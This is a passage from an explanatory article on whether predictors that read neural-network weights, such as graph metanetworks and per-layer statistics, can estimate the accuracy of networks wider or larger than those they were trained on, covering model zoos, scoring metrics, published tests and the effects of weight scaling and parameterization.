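# Can predictors that read neural network weights extrapolate to larger networks than they were trained on?

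## What is a weight-based predictor, and what would it mean for one to extrapolate in size?

A weight-based predictor is a machine-learning model that reads the weights of a trained neural network (the numbers set during training) and estimates some property of that network, most often its accuracy on a test. It doesn't run the network on any data. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, place the early work around 2020, when collections of trained networks had grown large enough for researchers to treat the networks themselves as data. Most work since then has fitted and tested predictors on networks of one or a few sizes. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, ask whether a predictor can learn from small networks and then give sound estimates for much larger ones.

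### Weights, width, depth and parameter count

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs suit the task. Researchers often call both "weights", since a predictor receives both.

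Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The parameter count is the total number of weights and biases. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual design for images, width is the number of filters in a layer, also known as channels. Each filter slides small grids of weights across the image.

Increasing a network's width raises its parameter count much faster than increasing its depth, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. For example, a CNN for greyscale images might have three layers of 16 filters, with 3×3 grids of weights, and a final layer that scores ten classes. Its layers have 160, 2,320, 2,320 and 170 parameters, for a total of 4,970. Doubling the width to 32 filters gives 19,146 parameters, nearly four times as many. With 512 filters per layer, the network has about 4.7 million.

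### The first large model zoo

Fitting a predictor requires a model zoo, a collection of trained networks whose accuracy is known. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues released the Small CNN Zoo, about 120,000 networks that all have the 4,970-parameter design above. They trained the networks on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). For each dataset they drew 30,000 training recipes at random, varying the optimizer, the learning rate, the starting weights, the share of the training data used and several other settings.

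They used each recipe only once. Two networks that share a recipe and differ only in their random seed are very similar. If one were in the training half and the other in the test half, a predictor would score well just because it had trained on a similar network.

The networks themselves were weak. The best reached 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, and a great many did no better than chance.

For each dataset, the team trained the predictors on 15,000 networks and held out the rest for a single final test. They compared a linear model, an ensemble of decision trees and an ordinary neural network, and the trees did best overall. The best input they tried was a set of 56 statistics per network: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles, computed separately for the weights and biases of each of the four layers. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0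 for a predictor that always guesses the average.

| Input to the decision trees | How many numbers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Final layer only | 170 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Statistics of the whole network at once | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
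| Training recipe, no weights | 7 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

Predictors did better when given 56 statistics computed from the weights than when given all the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that this is because computing quartiles requires sorting, which their models probably could not learn to do, and because a predictor with a shorter input needs fewer training examples.

A predictor that sees only the recipe (bottom row) already explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy, so the weights improve on a strong baseline. Part of the task was also easy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the three optimizers, the largest bias in the final layer was enough to separate networks that had learned something from those stuck near chance. Detecting failed training runs is easier than ranking good networks, and it raises a predictor's score substantially when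 the zoo contains many failures.

Anyone who has the test images can run the network and measure its accuracy. The 2020 paper acknowledges that this would be a very strong competitor. Its main reason for using only the weights was that they might reveal something about training, and saving computation was a minor benefit.

### Ways to feed in a network

Summary statistics are the most compact input. They don't record which neurons each weight connects, so reordering the weights within a layer doesn't change them.

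A flattened vector lists all of a network's weights. Its weakness is that the order is partly arbitrary. For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Neuron A multiplies the input by 2 and feeds the output with weight 3. Neuron B multiplies the input by −1 and feeds the output with weight 5. The network computes 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x), which is 6 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1. With A first, the flattened vector is (2, −1, 3, 5). With B first, it is (−1, 2, 5, 3), which differs in every position even though the network computes the same function.

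This is permutation symmetry: reordering the hidden neurons of a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, give the general form for one hidden layer. If the network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the fixed function, then for any permutation matrix P the weights PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ compute the same thing. The number of equivalent orderings is enormous. A layer of 16 filters has about 2 × 10¹³, and the three such layers of a Small CNN Zoo network together allow roughly 10⁴⁰. (Neuron rescaling, which changes the values of the weights without changing the function, is a further symmetry.)

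How much permutation symmetry matters depends on the property being predicted. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on implicit neural representations (INRs), small networks that each reproduce one image. The task was to identify the MNIST digit in the image from the INR's weights. An ordinary neural network given the flattened weights got 14.5% right, where guessing gives about 10%. Adding copies of the INRs with randomly reordered neurons to its training data raised that only to 21.0%. A predictor with permutation symmetry built in reached 92.9%.

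On the Small CNN Zoo, the flattened vector did well (see the table), and the symmetry-aware design had only a modest advantage over summary statistics on CIFAR-10, though a larger one on SVHN. An experiment in the 2020 paper helps explain the difference. It tested the tree predictor for flattened CIFAR-10 weights after shuffling the individual parameters within each of the three convolutional layers. Such a shuffle generally wrecks a network because it breaks up the filters, yet the predicted accuracy changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average. The predictor was evidently relying on the rough distribution of those weights and on the final layer, and hardly at all on what the convolutional layers computed. Those features carry information about accuracy but apparently not about the identity of a digit.

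Representing a network as a graph keeps its connections and drops the arbitrary order of its neurons. Lim and colleagues make each neuron or channel a node and each weight an edge, so a 3×3 grid of weights between two channels becomes nine parallel edges. A graph neural network, a standard model for graph data, then processes this graph. Every node starts with a short list of numbers derived from its bias, and every edge with one derived from its weight. In each round of message passing, every node receives messages from its neighbours, each computed from the neighbour's numbers and those of the connecting edge. The node adds up these messages and uses the sum to update its own numbers. After a few rounds, the model pools the whole graph into one prediction. Because the same small learned functions are used for every node and edge, reordering the neurons does not change the prediction. Researchers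 call this kind of predictor a graph metanetwork (GMN).

The choice of input also determines which networks a predictor can accept. A flattened vector changes length with width and depth, so a predictor built for 4,970 numbers cannot take 19,146. Per-layer statistics have the same length at every width but grow with the number of layers. A graph can represent a network of any width and depth. A predictor that accepts a larger network may still give poor predictions for it. Ma and colleagues point out that nothing in the design of earlier GMNs constrains their predictions at sizes they were not trained on.

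### In-distribution tests and size extrapolation

The R² scores in the table come from in-distribution tests, where the held-out networks had the same architecture, datasets and spread of recipes as the networks the predictor was trained on. Size extrapolation is a harder test, in which the input networks are wider, deeper or otherwise larger than any in the training set. Unterthiner and colleagues also tried their predictor on other architectures, and it did much worse.

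A test of size extrapolation needs test networks larger than any in the training set, not just a zoo of mixed sizes. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) trained predictors on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with 2 to 48 million parameters, and tested them on architectures absent from the training set. Those test networks fell within the same size range, so the experiment shows that a predictor can handle unfamiliar architectures but does not test it above 48 million parameters.

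Ma and colleagues give two reasons for wanting predictors that extrapolate. Large checkpoints (saved copies of trained networks) are the rarest because they cost the most to train, and a predictor needs thousands of comparable examples. Public repositories hold millions of checkpoints, but few are large. Zoos of larger networks also contain fewer examples. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 8,000 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, and 3,640 vision transformers with about 21 million, compared with the 120,000 tiny CNNs of 2020.

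The other reason is that training a predictor takes more compute as its input networks grow. A GMN processes every weight in every round, so doubling the width of the input networks roughly quadruples the work. The 21-million-parameter transformers become graphs with nearly 20 million edges each. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could not fit a standard GMN with more than one round of message passing on a graphics processor with 64 GB of memory, even at the smallest batch size. The 48-million ceiling in their mixed-size experiment had the same cause. Their own design avoids much of this problem by merging each layer into a single node after one detailed pass, but they acknowledge that networks with billions of parameters remain difficult. A predictor that could learn from small networks and still work on larger ones would avoid both the shortage of examples and most of the compute.

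### Scoring the predictions

This research often uses three scores, which can give sharply different assessments of the same predictor on larger networks. Here, y denotes the true accuracies, ŷ the predicted ones, and ȳ the mean of the true ones.

- R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)². It compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values. A negative score means that guessing the mean every time would have done better.
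- Kendall's τ looks only at order. Over all pairs of networks, it is the share that the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order (some studies use a variant that adjusts for ties). It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a random ranking.
- Recalibrated R² is the best R² obtainable after multiplying every prediction by one constant and adding another. It forgives predictions that sit on the wrong scale.

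A predictor can rank larger networks perfectly and still be badly wrong about their accuracies. Suppose three large networks have true accuracies of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and a predictor outputs 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. All three pairs are in the right order, so τ = 1. Each prediction is 0.15 too low, so the squared errors add up to 3 × 0.0225 = 0.0675. The squared deviations of the true values from their mean of 0.65 add up to only 0.005, so R² = 1 − 0.0675/0.005 = −12.5. Adding 0.15 to every prediction makes them all exact, so the recalibrated R² is 1.

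R² also depends on how much the test networks vary in accuracy. If the true accuracies had been 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, the same shortfall of 0.15 would have given an R² of 0.625. This is one reason to be somewhat careful with the 2020 figures, since that zoo mixed failed networks with working ones. On SVHN, predictions from the per-layer statistics had an R² of 0.986 but a τ of 0.85.

Fitting the two constants in recalibrated R² requires the true accuracies of some of the larger networks, which a user who wants to avoid running those networks won't have. The multiplier can also be negative, so a predictor that ranked the three networks backwards could still get a recalibrated R² of 1. Only τ, which would be −1, would show that the ranking was reversed.

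Real tests also show that a predictor can rank networks well but estimate their accuracy badly. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues fitted a GMN on CIFAR-10 CNNs with 16 filters per layer and applied it to CNNs with 512. Its τ was 0.761, and its R² was −1.450 before recalibration and 0.682 after. Without recalibration, the predictor could have helped someone choose the best network from a pool, but guessing the average would have been a better way to estimate a given network's accuracy.

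## How well have existing predictors read larger networks?

Few published tests apply a predictor to networks larger than those it was trained on. Ma and colleagues mention two earlier graph-based predictors that were tested on networks "a small factor wider", with only limited success: the GMN of Lim and colleagues, and the neural graphs that Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. Papers on summary statistics, and on encoders that cut the weights into pieces, contain a few more tests. Hardly any of this work was designed to study size, and most of the tests also changed the dataset or the architecture, so their scores mix the effect of size with the effects of those changes.

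### Networks up to twice as wide

Lim and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests. They trained two zoos of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers each. The first holds ordinary CNNs with one to three convolutional layers, one or two fully connected layers, and 970 to 21,165 parameters. The second holds networks with up to 87,658 parameters, about 6,000 of each of five types: the same CNNs, one-dimensional CNNs that treat an image as a single row of pixels, ResNets, small vision transformers, and DeepSets, which treat an image as an unordered set of pixels. Both zoos contain far better classifiers than the 2020 zoo, with accuracies of up to 77.5% in the first and 87.8% in the second.

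The team compared three predictors, each with about 750,000 parameters: their GMN, the Deep Meta-Classifier and DeepSets. The Deep Meta-Classifier, a 2020 design, slides a one-dimensional CNN along the flattened weight vector, so it accepts a vector of any length. DeepSets, used this time as a predictor, treats all the weights as one unordered set and ignores which neurons each weight connects.

In the size test, the predictors were trained on only the narrowest networks of each type and then predicted the accuracy of all the wider ones.

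| Type of input network | Width in training | Width in testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, both kinds | 24 | 28 and 32 | 1.17 and 1.33 |
| Vision transformers | 32 | 48 | 1.5 |
| ResNets | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| DeepSets | 32 | 64 | 2 |

Lim and colleagues also used only narrow networks to choose each predictor's learning rate. They then trained the same predictors on 15,000 networks drawn at random from all widths, and on only 1,500. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

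| Predictor | Training networks | CNN zoo: R² | CNN zoo: τ | Mixed zoo: R² | Mixed zoo: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 15,000, all widths | 0.978 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| GMN | 1,500, all widths | 0.876 | 0.797 | 0.918 | 0.828 |
| GMN | narrowest only | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.768 | 0.780 |
| Flattened vector | 15,000, all widths | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.883 |
| Flattened vector | 1,500, all widths | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.758 |
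| Flattened vector | narrowest only | 0.387 | 0.760 | −0.134 | 0.566 |
| Unordered set | 15,000, all widths | 0.778 | 0.697 | 0.562 | 0.559 |
| Unordered set | 1,500, all widths | 0.692 | 0.648 | 0.126 | 0.290 |
| Unordered set | narrowest only | 0.741 | 0.683 | 0.128 | 0.380 |

The GMN lost some accuracy on wider CNNs and considerably more in the mixed zoo. However, restricting training to narrower networks also shrank the training set, which confounds the comparison with the 15,000-network result. Lim and colleagues drew widths uniformly at random, so about 10,000 of the 30,000 CNNs should have the smallest width. They set aside 2,000 of those for validation, leaving roughly 8,000 for training. The same calculation gives about 11,000 training networks for the mixed zoo.

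In the mixed zoo, the amount of training data can't explain the drop. A GMN trained on 1,500 networks of all widths reached an R² of 0.918, while one trained on about 11,000 narrow networks reached only 0.768. Moving to wider networks must have lowered R² by at least 0.15, and probably by close to 0.2, although the two experiments also used different test networks, and R² depends on how much the test networks' accuracies vary.

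In the CNN zoo, it is harder to tell how much of the loss is due to width. The GMN's R² of 0.891 is only slightly above the 0.876 it reached when trained on 1,500 networks of all widths. Trained on 8,000 of them, it would presumably have come closer to 0.978 than to 0.876, so most of the loss is probably due to width, but Lim and colleagues did not run that control. The loss is small whatever its cause. A τ of 0.870 means the GMN put about 93% of pairs of wider CNNs in the right order.

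The CNN test was also milder than "larger networks" suggests. With 3×3 filters, the biggest training network (24 filters wide, three convolutional layers, two fully connected ones) has about 12,000 parameters. A test network 32 filters wide with two convolutional layers has at most about 11,800. So every test CNN with one or two convolutional layers, roughly two-thirds of the test CNNs, had a parameter count within the training range. The largest test network had about 1.7 times as many parameters as the largest training network.

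The flattened-vector predictor did much worse on R² than on τ. On wider CNNs its τ was 0.760, practically the same as after training on 1,500 networks of all widths, but its R² fell to 0.387 and varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.229). In the mixed zoo its R² was below zero, yet its τ was still 0.566. Ma and colleagues similarly found that a GMN ranked much wider CNNs fairly well but made predictions on the wrong scale.

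The unordered-set predictor's score fell least in the CNN zoo, from 0.778 to 0.741, but it started from a lower score than the others. In the mixed zoo it did poorly under every condition except the largest training set. Pooling all the weights regardless of position evidently generalizes fairly well to slightly wider CNNs, but the predictions are mediocre at every width.

### An optimizer applied to a network twice as wide

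Kofinas and colleagues built two versions of their graph-based predictor, a graph neural network and a transformer. For their test on a wider network, they trained a learned optimizer instead of an accuracy predictor. A learned optimizer is a model that replaces the usual update formula during training. At each step it takes the gradients of a network's weights and running averages of past gradients, and outputs a change for every weight.

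A learned optimizer, built in a graph version and a transformer version, was trained to train a small CNN on Fashion-MNIST, with 16, 32 and 32 channels in its three layers. It was then used on CIFAR-10 to train a CNN with 32, 64 and 64 channels and about four times as many parameters. All its settings were chosen on Fashion-MNIST. After 1,000 steps, the CIFAR-10 networks trained by the graph version had a test accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 59.1% for the best learned optimizer other than these two versions and 54.8% for Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer. The transformer version did better than the graph version on Fashion-MNIST (86.5% against 85.9%) but reached only 60.8% on the larger CNN.

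"Limited success" is a bit harsh for this result, since the graph version beat every alternative. But the network's width doubled when the dataset changed, and without a run of a small CNN on CIFAR-10, the two effects can't be separated. The result is also weak evidence about accuracy prediction, because an optimizer gets fresh gradients at every step and can correct earlier mistakes, whereas a weight-based predictor has to get a whole network right from one reading.

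### From tiny CNNs to ResNets

The biggest jump in size came in the first of these papers. Unterthiner and colleagues took their decision-tree predictor, fitted on 4,970-parameter CIFAR-10 CNNs, and applied it without any adjustment to 216 wide ResNets with 32 layers. Another team had trained these ResNets on the original colour version of CIFAR-10, 72 at each of three widths. The best had 93% test accuracy, far above any network in the Small CNN Zoo. A standard ResNet-32 has about 0.46 million parameters, so the narrowest ResNets had roughly 90 times as many parameters as a zoo network, and the widest had nearly 1,500 times as many.

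The predictor could accept these networks only because it ignored almost all of each one. Its input was 14 of the 56 statistics, the ones for the final layer's weights and biases, a list that has the same length for any network. On held-out networks from the Small CNN Zoo, these 14 alone gave an R² of 0.941. The final layer has 16 inputs in the zoo's networks, 64 in a standard ResNet-32, and 256 in a ResNet-32 four times as wide. The part that the predictor read was therefore 4 to 16 times larger than in the zoo, a much smaller increase than the parameter counts suggest.

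| ResNet width | τ with test accuracy | τ with training accuracy | τ between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| ×2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ×4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The τ of a random ranking of 72 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the predictor clearly did better than chance. At ×1 it ordered 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The middle width scored best, so the scores don't fall steadily with width, and the differences may be due as much to how the other team trained each group as to size. Training accuracy, which whoever trained the networks would also know, ranked them far better than the predictor did at every width (last column).

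Unterthiner and colleagues report no R² for the ResNets. Their predictor was trained on networks that never exceeded 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and decision trees cannot output a value outside the range they were fitted on, so its predictions for a network with 93% accuracy were bound to be much too low. Predictions were less affected when only the dataset changed. Predictors that used all 56 statistics and were moved between the four image datasets, with the 4,970-parameter design kept fixed, reached τ values from 0.60 to 0.80.

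### Encoders that cut the weights into pieces

A chunked encoder splits a network's weights into pieces of equal length, processes each piece with the same small model and merges the results. Larger networks produce more pieces. *Set-based Neural Network Encoding Without Weight Tying* (Andreis, Bedionita and colleagues, 2023) describes such a predictor. It pads each layer with zeros, cuts it into chunks of 32 weights, and labels each chunk with the type and position of its layer. It then combines each layer's chunks into one code, and the layer codes into one code for the network. The architecture does not enforce permutation symmetry, but a training penalty encourages the predictor to give the same output when neurons are reordered.

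Andreis and colleagues tested their predictor on an architecture it had not been trained on, using two CNN designs. One is the 4,970-parameter design of the Small CNN Zoo. The other has 8, 6 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, for 2,464 parameters on greyscale images and 2,864 on colour ones. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on which design the predictor was trained on in the main experiment, but a second experiment swapped the two designs, so one of the two went from the smaller design to the larger. In the main experiment τ was 0.49 to 0.66 across nine pairings of datasets, and in the reverse one it was 0.42 to 0.62. On unseen networks of the design and dataset it had been trained on, the same predictor had a τ of 0.86 to 0.94.

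Doubling the parameter count and changing the layer layout together lowered τ from about 0.9 to around 0.5. Transfer was about equally poor in both directions, which suggests that the unfamiliar layout caused most of the drop. Six of the nine pairings also changed the dataset, but that made little difference. The three that kept the same dataset averaged only slightly higher, with a τ of 0.59 against 0.57 in the main direction and 0.53 against 0.50 in the reverse direction.

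The same experiment is the only test of how well neural graphs predict accuracy across two fixed designs. Neural graphs averaged a τ of about 0.49 in the main direction, slightly behind the unordered-set baseline at 0.51 and well behind the chunked encoder at 0.57. Andreis and colleagues could not run neural graphs in the reverse direction, because they need a maximum filter size fixed before training. A graph can have any number of nodes, but its edges can only hold filters up to that size.

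The next test used transformers trained on MNIST, with about five times as many parameters as the CNNs. The chunked encoder's τ was 0.46 when it had learned from MNIST CNNs, 0.37 when it had learned from SVHN CNNs and 0.33 when it had learned from CIFAR-10 CNNs. The unordered-set baseline's τ was 0.19 to 0.20. Because the transformers also differ from the CNNs in architecture, we can't determine from this experiment how much of the drop in τ is due to size.

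Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, tested far larger networks with an encoder called SANE, which learns without accuracy labels by compressing short runs of weights and reconstructing them. A linear model then predicts each network's accuracy from the average of its compressed codes. On three zoos of ResNet-18s with about 12 million parameters, the R² was 0.879 for CIFAR-10, 0.922 for CIFAR-100 and 0.795 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Per-layer weight statistics predicted accuracy about as well. In each case, the linear model was trained on ResNet-18s from the same zoo. A predictor can therefore read networks of 12 million parameters when it is trained on networks of that size, but these results don't show whether it can when trained only on smaller ones.

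In their closest test of this, Schürholt and colleagues applied an encoder trained on Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18s to public ResNets and VGGs (an older family of CNNs) of many sizes, all trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. They measured the spread of each layer's codes and averaged it over the layers. They describe a strong correlation between this average and the networks' accuracy but give no coefficient, and they made no accuracy predictions that could be scored.

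Their explanation of the correlation weakens it as evidence. Deeper ResNets tend to be more accurate, and they also have more layers in the part of the network where the codes spread widely, which raises the average. The measure therefore grows with depth, and counting the layers might have ranked the networks just as well. A fairer test would compare large networks of the same size.

SANE can also generate weights. Schürholt and colleagues used an encoder trained on ResNet-18s for CIFAR-100 to generate starting weights for several ResNets, then trained those networks on Tiny ImageNet for five epochs. The generated weights did better than random ones, but their advantage shrank as the ResNets got larger.

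### Unfamiliar networks that were not larger

Several results cover networks of different sizes but don't test extrapolation, because the larger networks were not held out of training. Kofinas and colleagues built a zoo called CNN Wild Park from 117,241 checkpoints of 2,800 CIFAR-10 CNNs, which have two to five layers of 4 to 32 channels and various filter sizes, activation functions and skip connections. They split the checkpoints into training and test sets by training run, not by network size. The graph version of their predictor had a τ of 0.804 and the transformer version 0.817, against 0.719 for per-layer statistics. On the uniform Small CNN Zoo, all three scored between 0.915 and 0.935, so a mixture of architectures is harder to read even when the predictor has seen every size. The mixed-size vision transformers of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues are a similar case.

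Andreis and colleagues report another transfer, with τ of 0.61 to 0.68, to a zoo of SVHN classifiers that they call "a much larger architecture". These classifiers have larger filters than the Small CNN Zoo networks but only half as many parameters. The zoo comes from *Model Zoos* (2022), whose small CNNs have 2,464 to 2,864 parameters, and *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022) lists 2,464 for the SVHN networks.

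### The tests side by side

Among these earlier tests, only those of Lim and colleagues come with an R² for wider networks, and they went to at most twice the training width. The much larger increases in parameter count all came with a new architecture, and those papers report rankings or plots instead of errors. A dash in the table means the paper gives no such score.

| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Size ratio | R² | τ |
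|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, CNN zoo | width 24 | widths 28 and 32 | 1.2 to 1.3 in width | 0.891 | 0.870 |
| Lim and colleagues, mixed zoo | widths 16 to 32 | widths 28 to 64 | 1.2 to 2 in width | 0.768 | 0.780 |
| Kofinas and colleagues, learned optimizer | CNN with 16, 32 and 32 channels | CNN with 32, 64 and 64 channels | 2 in width | – | – |
| Unterthiner and colleagues | CNNs with 4,970 parameters | ResNet-32s in three widths | about 90 to 1,500 in parameters | – | 0.28 to 0.59 |
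| Andreis and colleagues, CNNs | about 2,500 to 2,900 parameters | 4,970 parameters | about 2 in parameters | – | between 0.42 and 0.66 |
| Andreis and colleagues, transformers | small CNNs | MNIST transformers | about 5 in parameters | – | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Schürholt and colleagues, public models | ResNet-18s, about 12 million parameters | ResNets and VGGs of many sizes | about 4 in parameters for ResNet-101 | – | – |
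| Kofinas and colleagues, CNN Wild Park | 4 to 32 channels | 4 to 32 channels | not larger | – | 0.804 and 0.817 |
| Andreis and colleagues, SVHN zoo | small CNNs | 2,464 parameters | not larger | – | 0.61 to 0.68 |

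## Why do predictions go wrong as networks get wider?

A predictor fitted on narrow networks can go wrong on wider ones for four reasons. Wider layers have smaller weights, the same training settings affect wider networks differently, wider networks are usually more accurate, and fitting a predictor to examples of one width doesn't determine what it does at another. Published tests don't separate these causes, but simple calculations and a few measurements give a rough idea of the size of each.

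### Weights shrink as a layer widens

Networks start training with random weights, usually drawn with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs a neuron receives from the previous layer. This keeps a neuron's total input about the same size at every width. For example, if a neuron has n inputs of size 1, the total has a variance of n × 1/n = 1.

A typical weight then has size 1/√n, which is 0.25 in a fully connected layer of width 16 and 0.044 at width 512. (With 3×3 filters, the fan-in is nine times the number of channels, so both sizes are a third as large, but their ratio is the same.) The table shows how this affects three simple summaries of the weights going into one neuron, assuming the weights are normally distributed. The last column gives the change as a number of standard deviations, measured across neurons at width 16.

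| Summary of one neuron's incoming weights | Width 16 | Width 512 | Change, in width-16 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 3.2 | 18 | +25 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.20 | 0.035 | −4.4 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matters because researchers commonly standardise a predictor's inputs, subtracting the training-set mean and dividing by the training-set standard deviation. At width 16, the results are mostly between −2 and 2. At width 512, an ordinary sum of absolute weights becomes 25. The raw weights become too small instead. Their standard deviation after standardisation is 0.18 rather than 1, so the layer resembles a narrow one in which nearly every weight is close to zero. Decision trees also fail, because the variance of a layer's weights falls from 0.0625 at width 16 to 0.002 at width 512. A tree that splits networks at a variance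 of 0.03 therefore puts every wide network on the same side.

Summing messages causes a similar problem inside a GMN, because a neuron that receives 16 messages at width 16 receives 512 at width 512. The smaller weights in wider networks don't compensate for this, because a learned message function generally gives a nonzero output for a weight of zero. At width 512 almost all the weights are close to zero, so the sum is roughly 512 times that output, or 32 times as large as at width 16. Summing over all neurons at the end has the same effect, since a network with three hidden layers has 48 hidden neurons at width 16 and 1,536 at width 512.

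Averaging over the whole network can also cause errors. The GMN of Lim and colleagues sums messages, then averages over all edges, with one edge per parameter. The final layer holds 3.4% of the parameters in the Small CNN Zoo design, but 0.1% when each layer has 512 filters. Its share of the average falls about 32-fold, even though it is the most useful layer for predicting accuracy. To counter the shrinking weights and this dilution, Ma and colleagues redesigned their predictors to multiply each weight by its fan-in and average layer by layer.

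The drift is small for small changes in width. Going from 24 to 32 filters, the widest step in Lim and colleagues' CNN test, shrinks a typical starting weight by only 13%, which may partly explain why their GMN lost so little there.

### The same settings train a wide network differently

Training networks of several widths requires a rule, called a parameterization, for how the initial weights and learning rates should change with width. The default in common software is standard parameterization (SP), which gives the initial weights in every layer a variance of 1/fan-in and uses the same learning rate for all layers and widths. The main alternative is maximal-update parameterization (μP), which Yang and Hu derived for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended μP to Adam.

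The table gives both rules. Fan-out is the number of neurons that a layer's weights feed into.

| | Input weights and hidden biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, SP | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in |
| Initial variance, μP | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² |
| SGD learning rate, SP | constant | constant | constant |
| SGD learning rate, μP | grows with fan-out | constant | falls as 1/fan-in |
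| Adam learning rate, SP | constant | constant | constant |
| Adam learning rate, μP | constant | falls as 1/fan-in | falls as 1/fan-in |

Each entry specifies scaling only up to a constant, and the constants can be chosen so that SP and μP are identical at any one width. A zoo of networks that all have the same width can therefore count as either, and the difference appears only when someone trains wider networks.

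With Adam, the problem with SP is that each step changes a neuron's total input by an amount that grows with width. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. For a single training example, a weight's gradient is the gradient with respect to the neuron's total input multiplied by the input that the weight acts on. The changes to the neuron's n incoming weights therefore reinforce one another and alter the total by about ηn. The starting weights have random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel and the initial total is about 1. With η = 0.001, one step changes the total by about 0.016 at width 16, 0.5 at width 512 and 8 at width 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by the fan-in, as μP does for hidden weights, makes the change the same at every width.

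With SGD the trouble starts at the output, as Yang and colleagues show with a tiny network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output. Its input weights U have size 1 and its output weights V have size 1/√n. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the weights become U + θV and V + θU, where θ depends on the data and the loss. The output for an input of 1 was V·U. It is now

V·U + θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V).

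The term θ(U·U) comes from the change in the output weights and is about θn, since U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1. The term θ(V·V) comes from the change in the input weights and is about θ at every width. The table below works this out for θ = 0.1, with μP set to match SP at width 16.

| Change in the output after one step | Width 16 | Width 512, SP | Width 512, SP with learning rate ÷ 32 | Width 512, μP |
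|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the output weights | 1.6 | 51 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| From the input weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

A lower learning rate stops the output from blowing up, but it also nearly stops the input weights from learning. No single learning rate works for both layers, so μP adjusts each layer's rate separately.

In practice, the best learning rate under SP falls as networks get wider. Yang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and found that the best rate fell by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest, or made training diverge. When Ma and colleagues fitted INRs to MNIST digits, the best learning rate under SP fell from 0.01 at width 24 to 0.0005 at width 1,024. Under μP, they tuned the learning rate only at width 24 and used that value at every other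 width.

Even with a retuned learning rate, the wide SP networks failed more often. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of INRs that failed to reproduce their image (mean squared error above 0.01) was 5.9% at width 32, 2.2% at width 96 and 19.5% at width 1,024. Under μP it was 2.7% at width 1,024. A predictor that reads the wide SP networks therefore gets worse inputs, which cause some of its errors. Ma and colleagues judge that this explains only part of the drop in performance, and that their predictors extrapolated poorly under SP for other reasons as well.

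μP does not stop the weights from shrinking. Hidden weights start with the same variance under both rules, and with Adam under μP each training step moves them by an amount proportional to 1/n. That is small compared with their starting size of 1/√n, so the shrinkage should largely survive training. The output weights start even smaller under μP, at 0.008 instead of 0.044 for width 512 (if the two rules match at width 16). However, multiplying them by the fan-in gives 4 at both widths under μP, compared with 4 and 23 under SP. A predictor that rescales its inputs in this way can therefore find the same range of output weights at every width, but only if the networks follow μP.

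### Wider networks are usually more accurate

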